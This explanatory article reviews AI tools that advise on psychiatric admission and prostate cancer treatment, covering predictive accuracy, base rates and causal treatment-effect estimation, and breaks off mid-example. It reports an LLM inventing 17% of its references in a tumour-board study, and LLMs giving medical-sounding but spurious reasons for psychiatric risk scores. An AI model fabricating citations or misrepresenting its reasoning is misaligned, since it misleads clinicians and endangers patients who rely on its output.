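# Using AI to guide psychiatric hospitalisation and cancer treatment decisions: accuracy, accountability and patient consent

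## The two decisions and the kinds of AI that advise on them

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician a score, a prediction or a recommendation about a patient. Doctors have long used simple versions, such as scales they score by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from the records of past patients, images of tissue or very large amounts of text, and apply those patterns to the current patient. They now advise on two of the gravest decisions in medicine: whether to admit a person to a psychiatric hospital, sometimes against that person's will, and which treatment to give a person with cancer.

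A psychiatrist in an emergency department may have an hour to decide whether to admit a stranger, relying on the patient's account of their own thoughts, with no blood test that can settle the question. An oncologist usually has weeks to choose a treatment, and can consult a biopsy, a scan and a guideline. Both must act on an estimate of what will happen later, and both hospitalisation and cancer treatment can do harm as well as good.

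### Admission to a psychiatric hospital

Most people who receive psychiatric treatment in hospital have agreed to be there, according to the NHS's *Mental Health Act* page for England (last reviewed in March 2026). This voluntary admission rests on informed consent, which means that a patient freely agrees to a treatment after a clinician has explained what it involves, its risks and the alternatives. Compulsory admission is admission under legal powers, without the patient's consent.

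Before any legal question arises, clinicians must decide whether the person needs to be in hospital. For people with suicidal thoughts, Alberdi-Páramo, Rodrigo-Holgado and Díaz-Marsá (2026), in *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry*, set out three things to weigh together. The first is current risk, which covers thoughts, intent, plans and recent behaviour. The second is the person's circumstances, including mental state, drug or alcohol use, support from others and the safety of the home. The third is the person's ability to cooperate with a plan and attend follow-up. The same level of suicidal thinking can therefore justify admission for one person and a follow-up appointment for another.

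Alberdi-Páramo and colleagues also distinguish acute risk (a recent escalation) from chronic risk (a vulnerability that may last for years). Someone with high chronic risk may be safer at home if nothing has escalated and support is in place, and repeated admissions can sometimes entrench the behaviour they are supposed to stop. Because the paper is a narrative review that draws partly on its authors' experience in emergency psychiatry, it is good evidence of how careful clinicians reason but much weaker evidence that this reasoning helps patients do better.

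If the person refuses admission and the clinician still thinks it necessary, the law determines whether the person can be detained. In England and Wales, two doctors and an approved mental health professional, most often a social worker, usually make the decision, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Being sectioned (in England and Wales)*. One of the doctors must have special certification in mental illness. The three can detain a person for up to 28 days for assessment, or for up to six months, renewable, for treatment. In the United States, an emergency hold, commonly of up to 72 hours, typically comes first. For a longer treatment commitment, a court must find that the person poses a danger because of a mental illness, according to *Involuntary Civil Commitments*, a review by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy.

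The legal grounds for compulsory admission vary but share a common core. *Compulsory admissions of patients with mental disorders*, a review of 40 European countries, reports that most require a mental disorder but do not treat it as sufficient. They usually also require danger to the person or to others. Italy is an exception. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* (2025) describes an Italian law that requires urgent need for treatment, absence of consent and lack of a suitable alternative, with no mention of danger. Many places make the lack of an alternative a separate ground, called the "least restrictive option" or "last resort". Of the five countries in *Mental health laws in Africa* (2026), Nigeria and Cabo Verde state it explicitly.

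English law currently requires the doctors to find a disorder serious enough to warrant detention, and to judge that the person ought to be in hospital for their own health or safety or to protect others. The *Mental Health Act 2025* will require that "serious harm may be caused" without detention or treatment, and that detention or treatment is justified "given the nature, degree and likelihood of the harm". Detention for treatment will also require that the treatment cannot be provided any other way. These grounds were not yet in force in April 2026; the UK government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper* gave 2027/28 as an indicative date. The relevance of software that outputs a probability will depend on which outcome it predicts, although any such software will look directly relevant to the legal test once "likelihood" is in the statute.

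Decision-making capacity is a patient's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a treatment choice. In England and Wales, compulsory admission can apply both to people who lack this capacity and to people who have it but refuse admission. Among the five African countries, only Ghana's law explicitly takes capacity into account.

### The choice of a cancer treatment

Decisions about cancer treatment start with the stage, which describes how large the tumour is and how far it has spread. Clinicians also consider biomarkers, measurable features of the tumour or blood that give information about the disease, such as a mutation in the tumour's DNA or the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often rises in prostate cancer. The stage and biomarkers largely determine the aim of treatment. Harsh treatment may be worthwhile when a cure is realistic. Otherwise, the aim is palliation,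 which means relieving symptoms and, where possible, prolonging life.

Guidelines then use stage and biomarkers to recommend treatment for groups of similar patients. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, assigns prostate cancers that have not spread to risk groups, and divides the intermediate group into favourable and unfavourable. For an unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer, guidelines typically recommend radiotherapy plus a few months of androgen deprivation therapy, drugs that suppress the male hormones that help the tumour grow.

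A recommendation for a group can be wrong for many of its members. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* that most men with localised prostate cancer who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases (spread to other parts of the body). Yet hormone therapy causes hot flushes, loss of libido and erections, muscle loss and thinning bones, and may affect the heart and brain. Many men have these side effects without any benefit, and nobody can tell in advance which men they will be.

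Many cases go to a tumour board, a meeting of cancer specialists that agrees a treatment recommendation for each patient. Berman (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, describes how a board that specialises in tumour genetics works. Members read the case histories beforehand and search databases by hand for drugs that match each mutation. At the meeting they propose therapies and settle on one recommendation, which goes to the treating doctor. In a 2020 global survey that Berman cites, the median time for analysis and discussion was 38.4 days.

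The patient still has to agree, and patients do not always want what their doctors want. In *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026) asked 200 Australian men with intermediate-risk prostate cancer and their clinicians to record separately, before seeing any AI result, whether they favoured hormone therapy. The clinicians favoured it in 92 cases and the patients in 59. After discussion, the pairs chose it in 74.

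### Four kinds of system

The systems that advise on these decisions differ in their inputs, outputs and, above all, their training targets, meaning what each system learned to predict.

A risk model uses a patient's health records to calculate a probability or a rank. Blankers, van der Post and Dekker (2020), in *Predicting hospitalization following psychiatric crisis care using machine learning*, trained ten such models on data from 2,084 people who had emergency psychiatric consultations in Amsterdam between 2004 and 2006. The models used 39 facts about each person, including age, living situation, a clinician's rating of suicide risk and the number of earlier admissions, to predict whether the person would enter a psychiatric hospital in the next twelve months. A model trained this way learns to predict what Amsterdam's psychiatric services did, including their mistakes, rather than who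 needed admission. Nine of the ten most informative facts concerned earlier use of psychiatric care.

These models were a research exercise on old data, but some risk models are in routine use. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs one called REACH-VET. It identifies the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk of suicide, and staff then contact them to plan for their safety and monitor them more closely, according to *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?*, a 2026 debate article in Psychiatric Times. REACH-VET works with outpatients, so its success would be weak evidence that a model can help decide whether someone may go home from an emergency department.

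An individualised treatment rule assigns each patient the option with the best estimated outcome for someone with their characteristics. Developing one requires much the same data as developing a risk model, plus a record of which treatment each past patient received. For each new patient, the rule estimates the outcome under each of two options and subtracts one estimate from the other.

*treatment effect = expected outcome with the treatment − expected outcome without it*

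The rule recommends the treatment if the gain exceeds some cut-off. A psychiatric version would estimate a person's chance of a suicide attempt if admitted and if discharged, and recommend the option with the lower chance. No past patient's outcome is known both with and without the treatment, so developers have to estimate the difference by comparing treated and untreated groups. The estimate is less reliable the more the groups differ in other ways. In psychiatry, such rules are still research tools.

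Models that read pathology images start from a biopsy slide that a laboratory has stained and scanned. Some of them copy the pathologist's own work and grade the tumour. Spratt and colleagues wanted something no pathologist can do by eye, which was to tell which men would benefit from hormone therapy. They trained their model in two steps:

1. A neural network processed more than 2.5 million small squares of tissue, with no information about what had happened to the patients, and learned to recognise recurring features.
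2. A second component combined those features with clinical data from 2,024 men and learned to output a score, "delta", for how much hormone therapy would lower a man's risk of distant metastasis. Men above the 67th percentile of delta counted as positive, the rest as negative.

The result is an individualised treatment rule that runs on images, so the categories overlap. In the development data, the men who received hormone therapy and those who didn't came from different trials, so the two groups may not have been comparable. The more important test therefore used a separate trial that had randomly assigned 1,594 men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Among men who tested positive, an estimated 14.4% of those given radiotherapy alone had distant metastases within 15 years, against 4.0% of those who also received hormone therapy. Among men who tested negative,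 the figures were 7.4% and 6.9%.

Artera, a company that employs several of the model's developers, now sells a test of this type. Wegener and colleagues, whose trial ran in partnership with Artera, report that the NCCN guidelines list the test as an option for sorting patients by risk, while in Australia it remains investigational. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* (2026) describes AI pathology tools of this sort as promising but not fully ready for deployment, partly because the evidence often comes from looking back at old trials.

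Large language models (LLMs) answer questions in prose. They are trained first to predict the next word in a text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage trains them to predict what happens to particular patients. In a feasibility study on past cases, Berman tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023 and that is far less capable than those of 2026. The model was given a cancer type, a mutation and a set of articles from PubMed, the main index of medical research. It wrote a paragraph with a recommendation, reasons and references, but 17% of the references did not exist. Berman concluded that such a model needs heavy supervision by clinicians.

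### What the accuracy figures mean

A model might flag people who are likely to attempt suicide in the next year. Its sensitivity is the share it flags among people who make an attempt, and its specificity is the share it doesn't flag among people who make no attempt. Both depend on the decision threshold, the probability above which a given action follows. Lowering the threshold means the model flags more of the people in danger but also raises more false alarms.

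The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is among the people assessed. Psychiatric Times gives the example of a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity where the base rate is 1%. Among 10,000 people, 100 will have the event, and the model flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900, so 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, a PPV of 8.3%. With a base rate of 20%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 69%.

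AUROC, the most common headline figure, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who has the event above a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The best model in the Amsterdam study reached 0.77, and a plain logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, reached 0.76.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten in a hundred people with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUROC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order, but a doctor who takes the new numbers at face value will underestimate everyone's risk.

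All of these terms describe how well a system predicts an event. Even high scores on all of them would not show whether treatment can prevent that event.

### Two patients

Ruth and Owen are invented. Ruth is 29 and has come to an emergency department at night because she keeps thinking about killing herself. She has made no attempt. She lives with her sister and wants to go home, and the psychiatrist who has talked to her is inclined to let her, with an appointment in two days. A model that runs on the hospital's records scores her as high risk. If the psychiatrist follows the score and Ruth refuses a bed, the next step is an assessment for compulsory admission.

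Owen is 72 and has localised prostate cancer of unfavourable intermediate risk. He will have radiotherapy aimed at a cure, and must choose whether to add hormone therapy. Guidelines lean towards adding it for men in his risk group. A model that analysed his biopsy slides predicts that he would gain little from it. In the trial by Wegener and colleagues, 170 of 200 men got the same result. Owen has read about the side effects of hormone therapy and would be glad to believe the prediction.

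The software's output favours an intervention Ruth does not want, but gives Owen a reason to skip one he would rather avoid. Owen can also refuse the intervention, whatever anyone else advises, while Ruth perhaps cannot. Still, both cases raise the same questions. Should the clinician defer to the system, meaning adopt its recommendation over their own judgement when the two differ? Who is accountable if the advice is wrong? What must the doctors tell Ruth and Owen about the software's role?

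## How well AI predicts suicide, violence and compulsory admission

A model can rank patients well and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose 100,000 people visit psychiatric emergency departments and 200 of them later die by suicide. A model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% flags 100 of those 200. It also flags 5% of the other 99,800, which is 4,990 false alarms. Of the 5,090 people flagged, 100 die by suicide, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 2%.

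The people the model flags are about ten times as likely to die by suicide as the average patient in the example, but the average risk is only 0.2%, so their risk is still only about 2%. To reach a PPV of 50% while identifying the same 100 people, the model would have to cut its false alarms from 4,990 to 100, which would require a specificity of 99.9%.

The same arithmetic has a compact form, which works for any test and any base rate:

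*positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)*

*odds after a flag = odds before it × positive likelihood ratio*

Here the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10. The odds of suicide are 1 to 499 before a flag and 10 to 499 after it, which is again a probability of about 2%.

This model's AUROC would still look good, at about 0.88 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. AUROC can be that high because it compares patients in pairs, one from each group, whatever the base rate. In practice, psychiatrists in the example would see 499 patients who will not die by suicide for every one who will. If only 20 people died instead of 200 and the model ranked patients just as well, the AUROC would still be 0.88, but the PPV would fall to 0.2%.

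### Suicide and self-harm

*Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 article, describes a meta-analysis of 365 studies in which Franklin and colleagues found that suicide prediction had not improved in 50 years and that no single risk factor predicted much better than chance. The article also points out that no therapist relies on one factor alone. Machine learning was supposed to improve prediction because it can combine hundreds of weak signals.

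*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In cohort studies (which follow a whole group of patients, most of whom never have the event), the models predicted suicide with an AUROC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. At the base rate of 0.7% in those studies, the PPV was 6%. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the AUROC was 0.80 and the PPV was 17%.

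Some studies report much better results, largely because of how they chose their patients. A case-control study compares people who had the event with people who did not, often in similar numbers, so the event is much more common in the study than in any clinic. For self-harm, case-control studies had a pooled AUROC of 0.93. One of them, by Metzger in France, had 390 emergency patients, a quarter of whom were cases, and a PPV of 97%. Sheu's cohort study followed 13,098 American patients from psychiatric emergency departments, of whom 2.3% harmed themselves within a year, and had a PPV of 12%. A reader who saw only the French figure would badly overestimate how likely Ruth is to harm herself if a model flags her as high risk.

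Spittal and colleagues also calculated what a flag would mean in different populations for a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, roughly the best pooled value they found:

| Event within one year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
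| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The useful-looking results in the bottom rows cover a full year, but someone deciding whether a patient can go home tonight needs to know the risk over the next few days or weeks, when fewer events occur. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, the chance of self-harm is 6.5% over a year but only 2.1% over four weeks. Even if the model's likelihood ratio doubled to 20, its PPV over four weeks would be just 30%.

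A low score is less reassuring than it seems. In the pooled results, 99% of the people rated as low risk did not die by suicide, but only 0.7% of all patients did, so rating every patient as low risk would have been just as accurate. More than half of the people who later died by suicide had been rated as low risk.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate either to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. They also claim that machine learning does no better than older risk scales, but this is less well supported, because they pooled only machine learning studies and relied on earlier reviews of other patients for the comparison.

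A better comparison tests a model and clinicians on the same people. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes such a comparison by Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues, covering 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in the United States. Clinicians had filled in a structured assessment and rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then checked emergency department records for suicide attempts in the next 90 days.

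In the emergency department, where 2.4% of patients made a recorded suicide attempt, the clinicians' ratings had an AUROC of 0.60 and the best models reached 0.76. For outpatients, the clinicians reached 0.77 and the models 0.87. The models used the 87 items that the clinicians had written down, so most of the gain came from weighing the same facts differently. Such a model can't replace the interview, because the interview supplies its data.

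The gap probably overstates the clinicians' weakness a little. Their four-point rating produces many ties, which lower the AUROC, whereas a model can give every patient a slightly different score. Still, the clinicians' AUROC of 0.60 is poor, which counts against leaving these decisions to clinical judgement alone.

The PPV was still low despite the better ranking. Spittal and colleagues, who also list this study, give a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 87% and a PPV of 2.2% over 180 days across all its settings. In the emergency department, 3.7% of patients made an attempt within 180 days. If the same sensitivity and specificity held there, the PPV would be about 17%, but the true figure is probably lower because the model ranked emergency patients less well than outpatients. These figures are for suicide attempts. For deaths within 90 days of an emergency visit for mental healthcare,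 one of Simon's 2024 models, tested on more than two million records, had a PPV of 0.3%.

Patients' own answers may predict suicide attempts better than their records do. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study of 1,818 emergency patients, found that models predicted attempts significantly better when they used a short questionnaire that patients filled in. Data from health records and clinicians' assessments improved the predictions further.

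### The veterans' programme

REACH-VET avoids part of the problem by flagging only the 0.1% of veterans with the highest predicted risk and offering them help. Nobody is detained because of a false alarm. But such a narrow cut-off is likely to miss most people in danger. In the invented example, flagging 0.1% would pick out 100 people, so the model would miss at least half of the 200 suicides even if every flag were correct.

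Two other models, which predict suicide among veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients, show how little a better algorithm can change the PPV. Both are in the review by Spittal and colleagues. Kessler's 2020 model had a sensitivity of 22%, while Yang's 2025 model had a sensitivity of 45% and a slightly higher specificity. The likelihood ratio almost tripled, from 4.4 to 12.3, but the PPV rose only from 1.2% to 1.6%, because Yang's model predicted suicide over 180 days instead of a year and suicide was rarer in its data.

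### Compulsory admission

Compulsory admission is a more common event than suicide among psychiatric patients, and hospitals record it reliably, so it should be easier to predict. Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, built a model for the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.3 million inhabitants. They proceeded as follows:

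1. They took the records of adults who had used the region's psychiatric services between 2013 and 2021, and set the model to make a prediction on the last day of each voluntary hospital stay. They left out anyone with a compulsory admission in the previous two years, because staff would already know that such a patient was at risk.
2. They turned each patient's recent records into 1,828 predictors. Of these, 694 covered things such as diagnoses, drugs, blood tests and earlier use of restraint. The other 1,134 came from the wording of clinical notes.
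3. They marked each discharge according to whether a compulsory admission began within 180 days. This happened after 1,672 discharges out of 50,364. (Their abstract gives the total as 50,634, but their results section has 50,364.)
4. They trained two kinds of model on 85% of the data and kept 15% for a final test, with no patient in both parts. The better one, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.84 in the test. A form of logistic regression reached 0.83.

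The PPV depends on how many patients the hospital is prepared to flag. Perfalk and colleagues report the following results for the better model, in test data where a compulsory admission followed 4.6% of discharges:

| Share of discharges flagged | Number flagged | Followed by compulsory admission | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,005 | 250 | 8% | 90% |
| 20% | 1,202 | 202 | 17% | 73% |
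| 10% | 601 | 146 | 24% | 53% |
| 5% | 301 | 109 | 36% | 39% |
| 1% | 61 | 32 | 52% | 12% |

At the 5% alert rate, the PPV of 36% is six times the pooled PPV for suicide in cohort studies, mostly because compulsory admission is more common than suicide. But the test data contained only 136 separate compulsory admissions, and several discharges can precede the same admission. At the 5% alert rate, the model predicted 49 of the 136 at least once. The model's AUROC of 0.84 was also higher than its average of 0.79 during training, which Perfalk and colleagues take as a sign of how uncertain the figure is. All the data came from one region, and most versions of the model gradually got worse with time after training.

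Excluding patients with a recent compulsory admission lowered the model's AUROC but made the model more useful. When the researchers put those patients back, the AUROC during training rose to 0.91. The extra accuracy came from predicting that recently detained people would be detained again, which their doctors could largely foresee without a model.

The developers intend the model for prevention. According to Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention*, a flag could lead to very close outpatient follow-up, so that staff notice and treat a relapse early. Among admissions that the model correctly predicted, the median time between the first flag and the admission was 70 days, which leaves time to act. Perfalk and colleagues also suggest crisis plans, in which patients set out in advance what should happen if they become ill.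 At a PPV of 36%, a hospital would offer fewer than two unnecessary plans for each one offered to a patient heading for compulsory admission, which seems worthwhile because the plans are cheap and harmless.

Using the same score to decide whether to detain someone would be a mistake. Like the Amsterdam models, this one was trained to predict what doctors did rather than who needed to be in hospital. It also makes its prediction when a person is well enough to go home and covers the next six months, whereas a detention decision concerns the person's condition now. If a hospital had detained everyone above the 5% alert line, 192 of the 301 people in the test would have been detained even though they had no compulsory admission in the following six months.

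A Dutch model shows again why PPV figures don't apply to populations with different base rates. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* reports that the model, which reads clinical notes, identified just over half of compulsory care cases 60 days ahead, with a PPV of 91%. These results are more impressive the rarer compulsory care was in the test data. If half the patients had gone on to compulsory care, a specificity of about 95% would be enough to produce them. With a base rate of 3%, closer to the Danish one, the model would need about 99.8%.

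### Scores from language models

None of the systems described so far is a chatbot, but a clinician can easily paste a case into one and ask how likely the patient is to need admission. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether irrelevant details change the answer. They invented 50 patients with 15 features each, such as age, diagnosis and depression score. Then they added up to 50 details of little or no medical relevance, five at a time, including eye colour, favourite sport and whether the person likes chocolate. They used four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini) and four wordings of the request, and ran every combination five times, for 44,000 runs.

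Panda and colleagues measured how far a patient's average score moved, in either direction, from the score without the added details. Their abstract reports a statistically significant effect "across all models and prompts", but only eight of the 16 combinations of model and wording met the stricter threshold of about 0.004 that they had set to allow for running many tests. GPT-4o mini's scores moved significantly further as more details were added under all four wordings. Llama met the threshold under three wordings and Claude under one. Three of Gemini's four tests found no significant effect, and the fourth (p = 0.005) just missed the threshold.

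Panda and colleagues also report that the first five details caused the largest jump, but some of that jump may be noise. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so two averages of five runs will usually differ a little even if nothing relevant has changed. A measure that ignores direction counts every such difference as movement.

The reasons the models gave for their scores are perhaps more troubling. One response added 0.5 to a patient's risk score because the patient had a driver's licence, and another subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual. Responses also cited giving blood and picking up litter as reasons for lower scores. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect what produced the scores, but clinicians would see them, and they sound like medical reasoning.

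The audit's larger limit is that its patients were invented, so there are no outcomes to check the scores against. It can show that a model is inconsistent but not that it is inaccurate, and a model that gave every patient the same score would get a perfect result. The audit also did not test whether race, gender or sexual orientation shifts the score, because these were among the 15 basic features.

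Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues (2025), in *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage*, gave 22 short cases to three versions of GPT-4 in August and September 2024, and asked two nurse practitioners to judge the same cases. The models' agreement with the nurses on whether the patient needed admission was 0.77 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models recommended admission four times when the nurses did not, and the reverse never happened.

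That is a fair result for models that are now old, but the test was easy. ChatGPT had written the first drafts of the cases, and the researchers excluded one case because the clinicians who reviewed it disagreed too much, although a second opinion would matter most in such cases. Since these patients were invented too, a "false positive" meant only that a model's answer differed from that of two nurses.

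### Violence and unequal errors

Predicting violence has the same base-rate problem whenever violence is rare, and the records are less reliable. Deaths by suicide are usually publicly recorded, but an aggressive incident on a ward enters the data when a staff member judges it to be aggression and writes it down. If staff do this more readily for some groups of patients than for others, a model trained on those records will rate those groups as more dangerous, and testing it against the same records will appear to confirm those ratings.

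An AUROC calculated for all patients together can look good even when a model harms one group more than another. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom become violent. A model catches 30 of the 50 in both groups, but wrongly flags 5% of the peaceful patients in the first group and 10% in the second, which is about 48 false alarms compared with 95. If a flag leads to closer guarding or a longer stay, peaceful patients in the second group are twice as likely to be subjected to it.

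Developers can find such gaps only if they look for them. Perfalk and colleagues, whose predictors include a checklist that staff use to rate the risk of violence, found that their model's performance was fairly stable across sex, age and several measures of timing, but they did not check it by ethnicity. Among the suicide and self-harm models in the review by Spittal and colleagues, one of the weakest was Haroz's, which predicted self-harm among patients of an American Indian health service. A flag from it raised the probability of self-harm from 1.9% to 2.5%, which hardly justifies an alert. Haroz's model also differs from the others in ways unrelated to its patients, so ethnicity may not explain the weak result. Even so, a hospital can't assume that an average from 53 studies will hold for the people it treats.

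### Whether a score should influence admission

According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, the guidance in England, Australia and New Zealand now advises clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's guidelines for care after self-harm, still expects a "risk formulation", an account of the patient's history, strengths, limitations and current state. According to the article, this is ambiguous because a formulation draws on much the same facts as the old scales. But unlike a scale, which sorts people into high and low risk, a formulation should explain why the patient is in danger and what might change that.

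NICE based its advice on the failures of older tools, so a defender of machine learning could argue that it is out of date. The study by Bentley and colleagues is the best evidence for that view. If emergency clinicians rank patients only slightly better than chance, ignoring a better ranking does not protect patients. Someone must still decide who goes home, and will use some estimate of risk with or without a computer.

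At a PPV of 2%, as in the invented example, admitting everyone flagged would mean admitting about 50 people who would not have died by suicide for each one who would. This could still be justified, because a death is far worse than an unnecessary week in hospital, but only if admission would prevent the death, which no risk score can show. The harm from the 50 unnecessary admissions would also not be small. Perfalk and colleagues note that involuntary admission can be traumatic, and a hospital that filled its beds with 5,090 flagged patients would have few left for anyone else, including the 100 people the model missed.

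The case for using scores is much stronger when the response is mild. A flag can reasonably prompt a doctor to ask about suicide, as doctors did after 42% of pop-up alerts in a trial at three neurology clinics run by Vanderbilt's medical centre (VUMC, 2025). It can also justify an earlier appointment or a phone call. Spittal and colleagues would stop rationing care by risk altogether. They want everyone treated in hospital for self-harm to get a needs assessment, treatment for whatever is raising their risk, and aftercare that has been shown to work. That would help the people with low scores who go on to die, but it would cost more than limiting care to the 5% with the highest scores.

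Ruth's score alone is a poor reason to overrule the psychiatrist. If it came from a model like Sheu's, about 12 in 100 people with her result would need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year. The psychiatrist should still find out what raised the score. It adds little if the reason was an admission years ago that Ruth has already talked about, but if it was an overdose last month that she didn't mention, the psychiatrist has learned something important and should ask her about it.

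## Predicting who is at risk and predicting who would benefit

Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two suicidal patients. Patient A has a 30% chance of attempting suicide in the next year, whether or not the hospital admits them. Patient B has a 12% chance if sent home and a 4% chance if admitted. A risk model would rank A first. But admitting 100 patients like A would prevent no attempts, while admitting 100 patients like B would prevent eight, so the bed should go to B.

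The relevant number is the treatment effect, which here is the risk of a suicide attempt with admission minus the risk without it. This is 30 − 30 = 0 percentage points for A and 4 − 12 = −8 percentage points for B, where a negative number means that admission lowers the risk. The risk without admission limits the possible benefit, since admission can lower a 1% risk by at most one percentage point. Within that limit, a patient at high risk can benefit greatly, not benefit at all or be harmed. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, which presents a risk model for veterans leaving hospital, likewise warns that the patients at highest risk are not necessarily the ones whom existing treatments help most.

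Nobody sees the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so a good result is weak evidence that the treatment worked. If B is admitted and makes no attempt, the psychiatrist may conclude that admission worked, but 88 of every 100 patients like B would have made no attempt at home either. Assuming that admission never provokes an attempt, only eight of the 96 who make no attempt after admission owe that to the hospital, and nothing distinguishes those eight from the other 88.

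*Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2025) explains that researchers can't estimate a treatment's effect on an individual, only the average effect among patients with the same recorded characteristics. When a treatment rule recommends admitting someone, it means that similar patients seem to do better on average when admitted.

The effect of hospitalisation also depends on the care a patient would get without it, because admission can add less when that care is better. A patient who goes home may get nothing, or may get a safety plan and prompt follow-up. *Beyond risk* (Greiner, Huber and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that linked a single session of this kind of planning and follow-up care to about 30% fewer later suicide attempts.

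### The veterans' study

Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the effect of admission in *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*. They analysed 196,610 visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics between 2010 and 2015 by US veterans who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. 71.5% of the visits ended in admission. Over the next 12 months, the risk of a suicide attempt, fatal or not, was 11.9% with admission and 12.0% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.4 percentage points in favour of admission to 0.2 points against it, so if the method is sound, the average effect is close to zero.

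Some groups of patients differed greatly from the average. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on the diagnosis. For patients who had only thought about suicide, or whose attempt was two to seven days old, Ross and colleagues mostly found no association. *Does Psychiatric Hospitalization Prevent Suicide Attempts?* (Sahai-Siddiqui, 2025) reports that the exception was people with depression who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier, for whom admission was associated with a lower risk.

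When Ross and colleagues let the estimate vary with each patient's characteristics, admission was associated with a lower risk of a suicide attempt in 28.1% of patients and a higher risk in 24.0%. They then simulated an individualised treatment rule based on these estimates, and found that it might reduce suicide attempts by 16% and admissions by 13% compared with current practice. Per 1,000 visits, about 100 patients would attempt suicide instead of 119, and there would be about 622 admissions instead of 715. Both could fall because the rule would stop admitting people whom admission seems to harm and admit more of those it seems to help.

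The researchers drew firm clinical advice from this, which Mendoza quotes in *Hospitalization Following Suicide Attempt May Benefit Some, but Individualized Approach Needed*. They said clinicians could reasonably treat admission as the default immediately after a suicide attempt. For other suicidal patients, it is "not a justifiable default approach", because it is associated with a higher risk in 20% to 40% of them and a lower risk in another 20% to 40%. The reliability of this advice depends on how well the researchers could separate the effect of admission from the reasons for it.

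### How to build a treatment rule, and how it can go wrong

Sverdrup and colleagues, who all worked on the veterans' study too, describe a method called a causal forest and use psychiatric admission as an example. It works roughly as follows:

1. Use what the records contained before the decision to estimate each patient's probability of admission, known as the propensity score. For one patient this might be 80%.
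2. Use the same facts to estimate the patient's expected outcome, ignoring whether the hospital admitted them. This might be a 12% risk of an attempt.
3. Subtract both estimates from what happened. If the hospital admitted this patient and the patient made an attempt, the remainders are 0.20 for admission and 0.88 for the outcome.
4. Look for groups of patients in which the two remainders are related differently. The program tries many ways of splitting the patients, such as above and below the age of 25, and keeps the split that makes the estimated treatment effects on its two sides differ most. It then splits each group again.
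5. Combine many such trees to estimate the treatment effect for a new patient, and recommend admission if the estimated benefit exceeds a cut-off. Test the result on patients whom the program has not seen.

The method depends on two conditions. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of admission and some chance of going home. If hospitals admitted every suicidal patient with severely disturbed thinking, researchers could never learn from their records how such patients fare at home. The second is unconfoundedness, which means that the records must include everything that affected both the decision to admit and the patient's later risk. Researchers can check for overlap, but they can't check for unconfoundedness.

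Unrecorded differences in severity are the obvious source of bias in estimates of how much admission helps. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who look identical in the records, half told the doctor about a firm plan to kill themselves, but the database has no field for it. Without admission, 20% of the patients with a plan and 4% of the others would make an attempt, and admission halves both risks. The doctors sensibly admit 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.
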